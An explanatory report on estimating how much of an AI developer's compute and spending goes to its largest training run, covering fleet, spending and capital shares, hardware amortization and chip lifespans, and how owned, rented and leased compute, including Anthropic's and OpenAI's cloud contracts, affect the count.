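# How much of an AI developer's spending goes to its single largest training run

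## What does it mean for one training run to take a share of AI spending?

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Developers do this on specialized AI chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's and Amazon's own chips. They network thousands of chips into a cluster to work on the same model at once. "Compute" refers to both this computing capacity and the work the chips do. People measure it in chips, chip-hours, dollars or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

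Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI developers use. The largest developers now have far more chips than that. A developer's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether it owns or rents them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

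### Training, inference and everything else

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments, while a program adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment. Post-training then makes the model usable. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or has it attempt tasks, scores the attempts and reinforces the behavior that scored well. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and each attempt is called a rollout.

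Inference is running a trained model, which doesn't change its parameters. Inference for users is called serving. Rollouts are also inference, but they happen during training, so training and inference overlap.

A simple division into training and inference also doesn't show much of the work that developers do. Denain and Wu (2026) write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before a developer starts the run that produces "the model with a name", it runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, tests which ideas work and trains models that it never releases. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, add the compute that developers use to run models in-house for research automation and monitoring.

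R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to develop models. The final training run is the part of R&D compute that produces the released version of one model, including post-training but not the experiments before it. The largest run is the developer's final training run that uses the most compute in a given period.

### What the money buys

Companies that own their computers pay for them through capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends in a year on lasting assets. In AI, these assets are chips, servers, switches, cables, and data centers with their power supply and cooling. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Their plans for 2026 add up to about $745 billion, based on figures in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian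 report on the companies' latest results.

A large part of such a budget isn't spent on AI chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, compared the companies' 2024 capex with estimates of their AI server spending by Omdia, an analyst firm. AI servers made up an estimated 55% of capex at Microsoft, 50% at Meta, 42% at Google and 33% at Amazon. The rest included spending on ordinary servers and buildings, and some of those buildings will hold AI chips in later years.

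Developers that rent their computers have a yearly compute bill instead of a capex budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Even when the chips are identical, the bill pays for their use during a period, while capex pays upfront for machines that will be used for years.

### Why "share" is ambiguous

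If a newspaper reports that a developer put a fifth of its AI spending into one model, a reader needs to know what counts as AI spending and which costs were attributed to the model.

The numerator can be a number of chips, the cost of the run or the price of the cluster. Published estimates use all three, sometimes under similar names. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024 counts the cost of renting chips in the cloud and explicitly excludes the capital cost of the data centers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses "investment in the largest training run" to mean the up-front price of the cluster's GPUs, other server hardware, switches and cables. Its median scenario puts that figure at $200 billion by 2030. The training run itself would cost far less, since the cluster remains in use after the run ends.

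The share also depends on what counts as part of the run. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI leaves out the "derisking runs" that prepare a final run. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training, and if a developer released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base model's compute only once. The 2025 forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

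The denominator varies even more. It can be the developer's own fleet, its yearly compute bill, the capex of its parent company or the world's whole stock of AI chips. Google shows how much this matters. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google as a whole owned roughly 5 million, and chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would then be about 13% of DeepMind's fleet, 4% of Google's chips and 1% of the world's. (Not every chip in the world total was running yet. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, the working stock was nearer 16 million.)

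Another possible denominator is R&D compute alone. Denain and Wu used it and found that final runs took a minority of R&D compute at three developers. A run's share of R&D compute is always at least as large as its share of all compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference, so a run that took 10% of the total would have taken about 20% of the R&D compute.

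Outsiders can rarely observe any of these quantities directly. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so there is no separate set of training chips to count. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

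### Three shares and one invented developer

People usually mean one of three things by this share. The fleet share is the fraction of a developer's fleet used for the largest run while that run lasts. The spending share is the cost of the largest run divided by the developer's compute spending in the year of the run. The capital share is the purchase price of the cluster used for the largest run divided by a year's capex.

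A hypothetical developer has 100,000 identical chips. It uses 40,000 of them for its largest training run for three months and for other work during the rest of the year. The size of the fleet stays constant, and every chip-hour costs $2. To calculate the run's share of capital spending as well, we can assume that each chip costs $40,000, including its part of the server and network, and that the developer bought the whole fleet this year and spent another $1 billion on buildings and power.

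| | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet share | 40,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 40% |
| Spending share | 40,000 chips for a quarter of a year, about $175 million | 100,000 chips for a year, about $1.75 billion | 10% |
| Capital share | 40,000 chips at $40,000, or $1.6 billion | $4 billion for the fleet plus $1 billion for buildings and power | 32% |

All three figures describe the same run. Under the two assumptions about the fleet and the price, the first two are linked by a simple rule:

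spending share = fleet share × length of the run in years

Here that is 40% × 0.25 = 10%. The hourly price cancels out, so the result would be the same at $1 or $5, but the length of the run still matters. If the developer kept the same 40,000 chips on the run for nine months, the fleet share would still be 40% but the spending share would rise to 30%. According to Epoch AI, nine months is about the longest run that makes economic sense. It expected training runs for the largest language models to reach that length around 2027 if the trend continued.

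Real fleets change in size, so the rule gives only a rough answer for them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled during 2025. If the invented developer's fleet grew steadily at that pace from 100,000 chips at the start of the year, a three-month run that started in January on 40% of the chips then available would use less than 5% of the year's chip-hours. A three-month run that started in October on 40% of the chips available by then would use about 13%.

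Unequal prices also change the result, but they are easier to correct for. Developers tend to want their newest chips for their largest run. If the 40,000 chips cost twice as much per hour as the other 60,000, the spending share rises from 10% to about 14%. If they are also twice as fast, they make up 57% of the fleet in H100-equivalents instead of 40%, and a quarter of 57% is also about 14%. So the rule still works if one counts computing speed instead of chips, provided that price is proportional to speed.

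A final run that accounts for 10% of spending will usually account for more than 10% of the FLOP because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

The capital share is the least stable of the three because its numerator and denominator can come from different years. If the developer had bought its chips a year earlier and spent only $1 billion on capex this year, its capital share would be 160%. If it were a division of a company with $50 billion of capex, the share would be about 3%. The training run is the same in both cases, so a capital share is informative only if the reader also knows who paid for the cluster and when.

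### Why forecasts depend on it

Nobody can look up the size of the largest training run of 2030, but there are estimates of total investment, chip production and power supply for that year. Forecasters therefore often start from a total and multiply it by the part that one run can get. In terms of money the calculation looks like this:

FLOP of the largest run = yearly capex × capital share × computing speed per dollar of hardware × length of the run

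Speed here means the speed the chips achieve in practice, which is well below their peak. Because the forecast multiplies its inputs, if the true share is half what the forecaster assumed, the largest run will be half as large as forecast, even if the other estimates are accurate.

Epoch AI used this method in the 2024 forecast that described the Llama run, but with electrical power in place of money. It assumed that the company with the most capacity would have 33% of the power available to AI data centers in the United States and could devote 80% of that share to one run. The product is about 26%, so 30 gigawatts of total capacity would allow a run of 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI's range for the product was 16% to 40%, which would allow a run of about 5 to 12 gigawatts with the same capacity.

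Kumar and Manning projected how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments write into law, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. They estimated the world's total AI compute, assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, and gave the largest model between 5% and 50% of that training compute, which is 2% to 20% of all AI compute. The 5% to 50% range is a share of the compute used to train all developers' released models, so it cannot be substituted for any of the three shares above. The largest model's share has also varied widely from year to year. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46% of the recorded training compute for 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% for 2022. Kumar and Manning warn that low values of the share can change their projections substantially.

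In Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the share shifts the predicted arrival of a run of a given size by about a year and a half. Mistaking the invented developer's spending share of 10% for its fleet share of 40% is a fourfold error, worth about eleven months. This mistake is easy to make because the spending share already accounts for the length of the run. Anyone who multiplies a fleet by the spending share, and then by the number of days the run lasts, counts its length twice.

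The share can also change during the forecast period. Epoch AI has argued that if the supply of new compute slows, developers could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction of their compute. If a developer's fleet triples each year and its runs do not become longer or more efficient, sustaining that growth would require the largest run's share of the fleet to rise by two-thirds each year. A share that starts at 40% would reach 67% after one year and would have to exceed 100% after two.

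## Why does a training run cost far less than the cluster it runs on?

Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At $40,000 each, the price the invented developer paid, those chips would cost $640 million. Using them for the 72 days of the run would cost about $55 million at $2 per chip per hour. The gap exists because chips work for years and the run needed them for ten weeks. When the run ended, Meta still had the cluster and could use it to train other models or serve users. The size of the gap depends on how long the run lasts and how long the chips stay useful.

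### Two ways to price a run

The simpler method needs only the number of chips, the length of the run and a price:

cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

For Llama, 16,000 chips × 72 days × 24 hours comes to 27.6 million chip-hours, which gives the $55 million above. Outsiders often don't know how many chips a developer used or for how long. They may still be able to estimate the FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of training text, and work back to the chip-hours:

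chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could run if it never had to wait for data from memory or other chips, as it does in a real run. Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. At that speed, Meta's 16,000 chips would have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 72 days. Training Llama took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so utilization was about 41%.

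An analyst who knew only the FLOP would have to guess the 41% utilization, and the cost estimate depends heavily on that guess. Denain and Wu used this second method to price the runs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections, at 15% to 35% utilization in pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, a run of Llama's size could cost from $48 million to $225 million. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, where the FLOP count was also uncertain, they estimated $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million.

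Reinforcement learning makes utilization harder to estimate. A model generates its rollouts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. An operation at 5% utilization costs five times as much as one at 25%, so a run with a lot of reinforcement learning can be expensive relative to its FLOP count. Chips also have a higher peak speed when they use less precise number formats, so an analyst who combines the peak speed of one format with the utilization of another will get the wrong number of hours.

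### Purchase price and amortized cost

A company that owns its chips has no hourly bill, so an analyst has to derive a price from what the company paid for the hardware. Amortization spreads the purchase price over the hardware's working life and charges the run for the part it used. If the price is the same for every day of that life, the formula is:

cost of the run = purchase price × length of the run ÷ working life

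A $100 billion cluster that lasts five years costs about $55 million per day. A run that occupies all of it for 100 days costs $5.5 billion before energy, and a 270-day run costs about $15 billion.

This calculation assumes that the cluster is used for other useful work for the rest of the five years. If the developer used it for one 100-day run and then switched it off, the run would have cost the full $100 billion. The developer also needs access to the whole cluster before the run can start, even if the run accounts for only a small share of the cluster's price.

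A company could put an entire year's capex of $100 billion into this cluster and use the whole cluster for one 100-day run. The run's capital share would be 100%. The cluster's amortized cost is $20 billion a year, so the run would cost about $5.5 billion. If the company had no other computers and the cluster operated all year, the run's spending share would be 27%. Dividing the run's cost by the year's capex would give only 5.5%, which makes the run look minor even though it used all the company's chips for 100 days.

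Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, used a different kind of amortization. They charged each run for the value that its chips lost while the run lasted. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, so they used the historical rate of that improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. At this rate, hardware that cost $100 is worth about $72 after one year and $52 after two. Their formula is approximately:

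cost of the run = value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly loss into a continuous rate. A 100-day run on a new $100 billion cluster would then cost $8.8 billion, or $6.4 billion if the cluster was already a year old. Writing the cluster off evenly gives $5.5 billion in both cases, which understates the cost for developers that train on the newest chips.

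Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy. One can roughly reproduce the $40 million from the $800 million. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100 had been available for more than a year and a half when the run began, so $800 million of hardware would have fallen in value to about $460 million. Over 95 days of use, it would have lost another 8%, or about $39 million.

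Across the models in the study, AI chips made up an average of 44% of the amortized cost. Other server components accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. At that proportion, energy would add about half a billion dollars to the $5.5 billion run. The figures exclude buildings, maintenance and data center staff.

The paper estimates that its amortized figures are accurate only to within a factor of three or four for GPUs, and a factor of five for Google's chips, which Google doesn't sell. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Only two models had enough published information to check both methods. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the amortized method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million, while the project's budget and energy records imply about $1.2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the methods gave $0.7 million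 and $1.5 million, and the training log implies $2 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times. Two small runs are weak evidence about a run that costs a thousand times more, but they are a reason to treat amortized hardware and energy as the lower end of what a run costs.

### How long a chip stays useful

If a developer writes off the price of its chips evenly over their life, halving that life doubles the hardware cost of the run. The table gives this cost for a run that occupies a whole $100 billion cluster.

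| Working life of the cluster | 100-day run | 270-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $13.7 billion | $37.0 billion |
| 3 years | $9.1 billion | $24.7 billion |
| 4 years | $6.8 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 5 years | $5.5 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 6 years | $4.6 billion | $12.3 billion |

People disagree about how long chips stay useful, and so about which row is right. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that chips are useful for one to three years, although companies write them off over five or six. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia defended a useful life of four to six years, according to SpaceDaily.

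Estimates of a chip's useful life differ partly because they define "useful" differently. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train frontier models, which it defined as the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used this way, the median time from the chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A developer that buys a chip two years after its release may therefore be able to train frontier models on it for only about two more years.

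The chips can do other work after the training run ends. Alphabet's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips had "100% utilization", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). (He presumably meant that the chips were always busy, which is different from running at peak speed.) According to Fortune, the research firm Alpine Macro argues that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, and that serving users creates demand for older chips.

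But an old chip can be in constant use and still be worth little. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour in December 2025, more than five years after its release, and argues that this barely covered the cost of operating it. If so, the buyer had to recover nearly all of the purchase price in the earlier years, and a training run in those years should be charged a larger share of that price. Writing the chips off evenly over five or six years would then understate the cost of an early run, even if the chips last that long.

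Cottier and colleagues' method is less sensitive to the assumed rate at which chips lose value. When they roughly doubled that rate, to 0.3 orders of magnitude per year, their estimates rose by only 30% on average. Faster depreciation means a run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but chips that are already a year or two old are also worth less when the run starts.

The dispute over chip life affects the spending share less than the table suggests. A shorter life raises the cost of the developer's other work as well as the run, so it cancels out just as the hourly price does, and the invented developer's share stays at 10%. Chip life changes the share only if the analyst amortizes the run but not the spending, as in the newspaper's 5.5%, or if the run uses chips of a different age from the rest of the fleet.

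### The $200 billion cluster of 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need clusters that cost about $200 billion, while the amortized cost of developing an individual model will be "billions of dollars". Treating the cluster's cost as the model's cost would therefore overstate it by a factor of ten or more.

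The two projections are consistent if the run is short. Spread over five years, a $200 billion cluster costs about $110 million per day, so a run that uses all of it costs less than $10 billion if it lasts up to 91 days and about $30 billion if it lasts 270. According to the report, the amortized compute cost of a frontier model was reaching hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and had been growing 2.5-fold per year. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by almost 100, turning $100 million into about $10 billion and $300 million into about $30 billion. "Billions" is therefore probably an understatement if both trends continue, though even a $30 billion model would cost only 15% as much as its cluster.

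In an older projection, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million and projected that costs would grow 2.4-fold per year.

### Why developers don't train for years

Since a developer has already paid for its cluster, it might seem sensible to keep one run going for two or three years and get a much larger model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out why this would usually be a mistake. In their model, a developer has a fixed budget for chips and wants to finish by a certain date. If it buys the chips and starts early, it has more time to train. If it waits, it gets better chips for the same money. When chips improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the total compute by the deadline is proportional to:

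*e*^(*g* × start date) × (deadline − start date)

For a fixed end date, a run gets the most training done if it lasts 1/*g* years, where *g* is the annual growth rate of training productivity. Starting a day later makes each remaining day slightly more productive but leaves one less day to train. The lost day is a small fraction of a long run, so waiting increases the total amount of training, but in a run shorter than 1/*g* years the loss is greater than the gain.

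If only chips improved, the optimal training run would last 3.6 years, based on the improvement rate of 0.281 per year that Sevilla and colleagues used. Better algorithms shorten the optimum because a developer largely commits to a training recipe at the start, and a competitor that begins later can use a better one. Including a 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress reduced the optimum to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to a threefold improvement per year in algorithms and 1.35-fold in chips. Together that is about fourfold per year, or a continuous rate of 1.4. The optimal length is the inverse of that rate, 1/1.4 of a year or 8.6 months, which is the source of the nine-month limit. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

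Rising budgets could lower the limit further, because a developer that waits may also have more money to spend. In the 2022 model, adding this effect to the other two reduced the optimal run length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI left this effect out of the update, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort. In May 2026, it added a case to the original report in which budgets rise, developers add chips during the run, and the algorithm stays fixed. With the 2022 growth rates, the optimal length is then 10.2 months.

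*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. It found that past run lengths were consistent with all of the model's upper limits except the shortest, but this is weak support for the model, since a two-month run is consistent with any limit above two months. The paper still expects a limit of around a year to roughly hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

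There is also reason to expect most runs to be well short of nine months. The model maximizes what a developer gets from a fixed purchase of chips by a deadline, and it assumes the chips have no value after the run, whereas amortizing them assumes they do. By the same formula, a 100-day run with the same budget and deadline achieves 71% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, counting the benefit of better algorithms, and occupies the hardware for 38% as long. A developer that needs its chips for users and experiments may well prefer the shorter run. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar point about renters, who pay only for the hours they use and so have a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on many more chips, as long as the cloud company has enough of them.

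Publicly known run lengths are well below the limit. Llama took 72 days and GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100, which suggests that large runs between 2022 and 2024 lasted two to three months. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast allowed for two to nine months. Run lengths for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, but *AI in 2030* projected that future growth in training compute would come from more chips, with runs still lasting months. The public figures are too few and too old to show whether the largest developers have settled on about two months in 2026.

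In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) reports that developers in a couple of dozen recent production runs trained moderately sized models for hours or days where they might once have trained for weeks or months. Lockwood designed AI training clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data storage company. He doesn't say that any of these were the largest runs of leading developers, so they are poor evidence about the frontier. But his practical reasons for shorter runs apply to large runs too. Engineers have to watch a run day and night, and a run can go wrong in a way that makes the model useless, which is much better to discover after hours than after weeks.

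Using more chips for less time costs about the same if the chips work together as efficiently. Meta could in principle have trained Llama on 32,000 chips in 36 days. The run would have used the same number of chip-hours and the same share of Meta's spending, but twice the share of its fleet. The cost of a run alone is therefore not enough to infer how much of its fleet a developer used. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need to enlarge their training clusters faster to maintain the same growth in compute. Longer runs had been increasing compute by a factor of 1.4 per year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to them.

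An hourly price can also understate what a run costs a developer that is short of chips. Transformer reported an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used about half of them for three months. At $2 an hour each, those chips would have cost about $1.1 billion. But OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments, and Josh You thought committing so many to one run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

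## How do owned and rented computers change the count?

The invented developer bought its 100,000 chips for $4 billion and spent another $1 billion on buildings and power. If it had rented the same chips from a cloud company at $2 an hour, the cloud company would have reported the $5 billion as capex. The developer would have reported about $1.75 billion a year in rent and no capex. The run's spending share would still be 10%, but its capital share would be undefined, because the developer would have no capex to divide by.

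Anthropic is close to this case. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment (capex) in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the same six months. A $4 billion training cluster would cost more than eight times Anthropic's capex for that half-year, even if Anthropic could rent the cluster without difficulty.

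### One set of chips in two accounts

An analyst adding up the industry's AI spending can count what the owners of computers spend or what the users pay, but not both. The cloud company's $5 billion of capex and the developer's $1.75 billion in annual rent are for the same chips, so adding them to get $6.75 billion would count those chips twice. The cloud company uses the rent to recover what it paid for the chips, cover power and staff, and make a profit. Adding five years of rent, about $8.8 billion, to the capex would also double count.

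The $410 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent on capex in 2025 already includes many of the chips behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud bills, so adding those bills to the total would count the cost of those chips twice. Chip counts have the same problem. Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Adding Google's 5 million H100-equivalents to Anthropic's 1.2 million would double-count every Google chip that Anthropic rents.

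Some computers appear in more than two sets of accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces Anthropic's obligations through other companies' filings. One company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, guarantees $29 billion of it. The loan, the guarantee and the lease all relate to the same machines.

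Anyone who treats the four technology companies as the whole industry will make the opposite mistake and miss those chips, because a separate company bought them and they don't appear in the four companies' capex.

### What an hour costs the owner and the renter

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips, according to industry estimates in *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*, an October 2025 Romanian news report by Mediafax. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Dividing the costs by that number gives about $38,000 for chips and $16,000 for buildings and other equipment per H100-equivalent. The table converts these amounts to an hourly cost, using assumed values for working life, electricity and return on investment.

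| Owner's cost | Assumption | Per H100-equivalent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $38,000 over five years | $0.87 |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $16,000 over 15 years | $0.12 |
| Electricity | 1.1 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.09 |
| Return on the money invested | 10% a year on half the purchase price, the average amount not yet recovered | $0.31 |
| Total | | $1.39 |

This is a rough estimate. OpenAI's fleet includes older chips, and a new data center gets more computing power from each gigawatt, which would lower the cost. But the table leaves out staff, repairs and idle time, and a three-year chip life would add $0.58 an hour.

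OpenAI's cloud bill gives a rental price to compare with the owner's cost. Media reports put the bill at $16 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents that year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year. The bill then works out to about $2 per chip-hour, which is $0.61 more than the owner's cost. That difference would have to cover everything missing from the table as well as the cloud companies' extra profit.

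Anthropic has paid considerably more for some of its chips. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus of June 2026 gave a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or $5.27 per chip-hour. Many of these chips are faster than an H100. Most are in the Colossus 1 data center, which has over 220,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If the remaining chips are on average at least as fast as those in Colossus 1, Anthropic agreed to pay no more than about $3.90 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI had suggested that the price might include a large premium.

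A training run that uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. If the developer owns the computers, the run would cost about $260 million counting only the chips, building and electricity, or about $330 million if the return on investment is included. Renting computers for the same run would cost $480 million at OpenAI's average rate and up to $940 million at the Colossus price.

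If the analyst uses one hourly price for the whole fleet, that price, including the provider's profit, cancels out of the spending share. At OpenAI's average rent, the run would account for 3% of the company's $16 billion bill for 2025. But if the analyst calculates the run's cost from the price of the hardware and divides it by the rental bill, the share falls to 1.6%. Using the Colossus price for the run would raise the share to almost 6%.

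Market prices can also distort a run's share of spending when a developer has a long contract. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% that year. If a developer still pays older, lower rates, pricing its run at the new market rate would overstate the run's share of its bill.

### When a lease counts as capex

Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease only if the customer controls the use of specific equipment. Many cloud contracts don't meet this condition, because the provider decides which machines to use and can replace them. The customer is then buying a service. It reports the cost as it receives the service, and even a very large contract adds nothing to its capex.

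If a contract contains a lease of more than a year, the customer records an asset and a matching debt when the equipment becomes available. The debt equals the present value of the payments, which is roughly their total minus interest. Leases that resemble a purchase on credit are finance leases, and the others are operating leases. Companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the equipment's remaining life or if the present value of the payments is at least 90% of the equipment's value. A five-year lease on new chips with a six-year life would meet the first test.

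Companies also count finance leases differently in the capex they announce. Microsoft adds the full value of the equipment when the lease starts, while Meta adds only the principal it repays during the period. The table shows the first year of using $100 million of servers with a five-year life. The leases run for five years at an assumed 9% interest, with equal payments at the end of each year.

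| Arrangement | Capex in the first year | Cost of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Buying with cash | $100 million | $20 million of depreciation |
| Finance lease, with capex counted as Microsoft does | $100 million | $20 million of depreciation and $9 million of interest |
| Finance lease, with capex counted as Meta does | $17 million | $20 million of depreciation and $9 million of interest |
| Operating lease | None | $26 million of rent |

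So the same servers can add between $0 and $100 million to a year's capex. The lease classification also affects the yearly compute bill, because companies usually report interest on a finance lease separately from operating costs. This makes the bill smaller than it would be with an operating lease.

The count also depends on when leases start. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Those leases were not yet on its balance sheet as assets or debts, and will be added in stages as the equipment and buildings become available. Some of the power agreements run for 20 years.

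### OpenAI rents from several clouds

OpenAI rents computers from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That pays for only one year of use. At $2 an hour, renting an H100-equivalent for a year costs about $17,500, while the chip and its share of the building cost about $54,000, roughly three times as much. At that ratio, $50 billion would rent about $150 billion worth of hardware and buildings, some of which the owners bought in earlier years.

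Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its cloud service for its own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue, but it doesn't control these computers and can't move them to a training run, so they don't belong in its fleet. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%. With a 25% increase, a run that uses 40% of OpenAI's fleet would use only 32% of the larger total.

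### Anthropic commits to pay before it knows what it will train

Anthropic uses both cloud contracts and direct leases of chips. It filed its public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on October 26, 2026, and Tom's Hardware collected the terms of Anthropic's largest agreements.

| Provider | What Anthropic agreed to pay | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for leases of Google's TPU chips | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases, starting in stages from 2026 | Only after a default |
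| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

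Chip leases let a developer use hardware without a cloud company in between. Epoch AI describes one in which investors lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan, and Broadcom provides a guarantee. An analyst could count the purchase of the racks or Anthropic's lease payments, but the loan isn't additional compute spending.

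Anthropic may also borrow to pay for the leases. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) describes up to $42 billion in financing tied to a $125.2 billion TPU lease, with capacity starting in 2027. The loan could cover about a third of the lease, but it would not add compute or raise the cost of using it, so adding the $42 billion to the $125.2 billion would be another double count.

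Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer owes a minimum amount even if it uses less. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That report, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, said that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic had then agreed to spend either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of usage.

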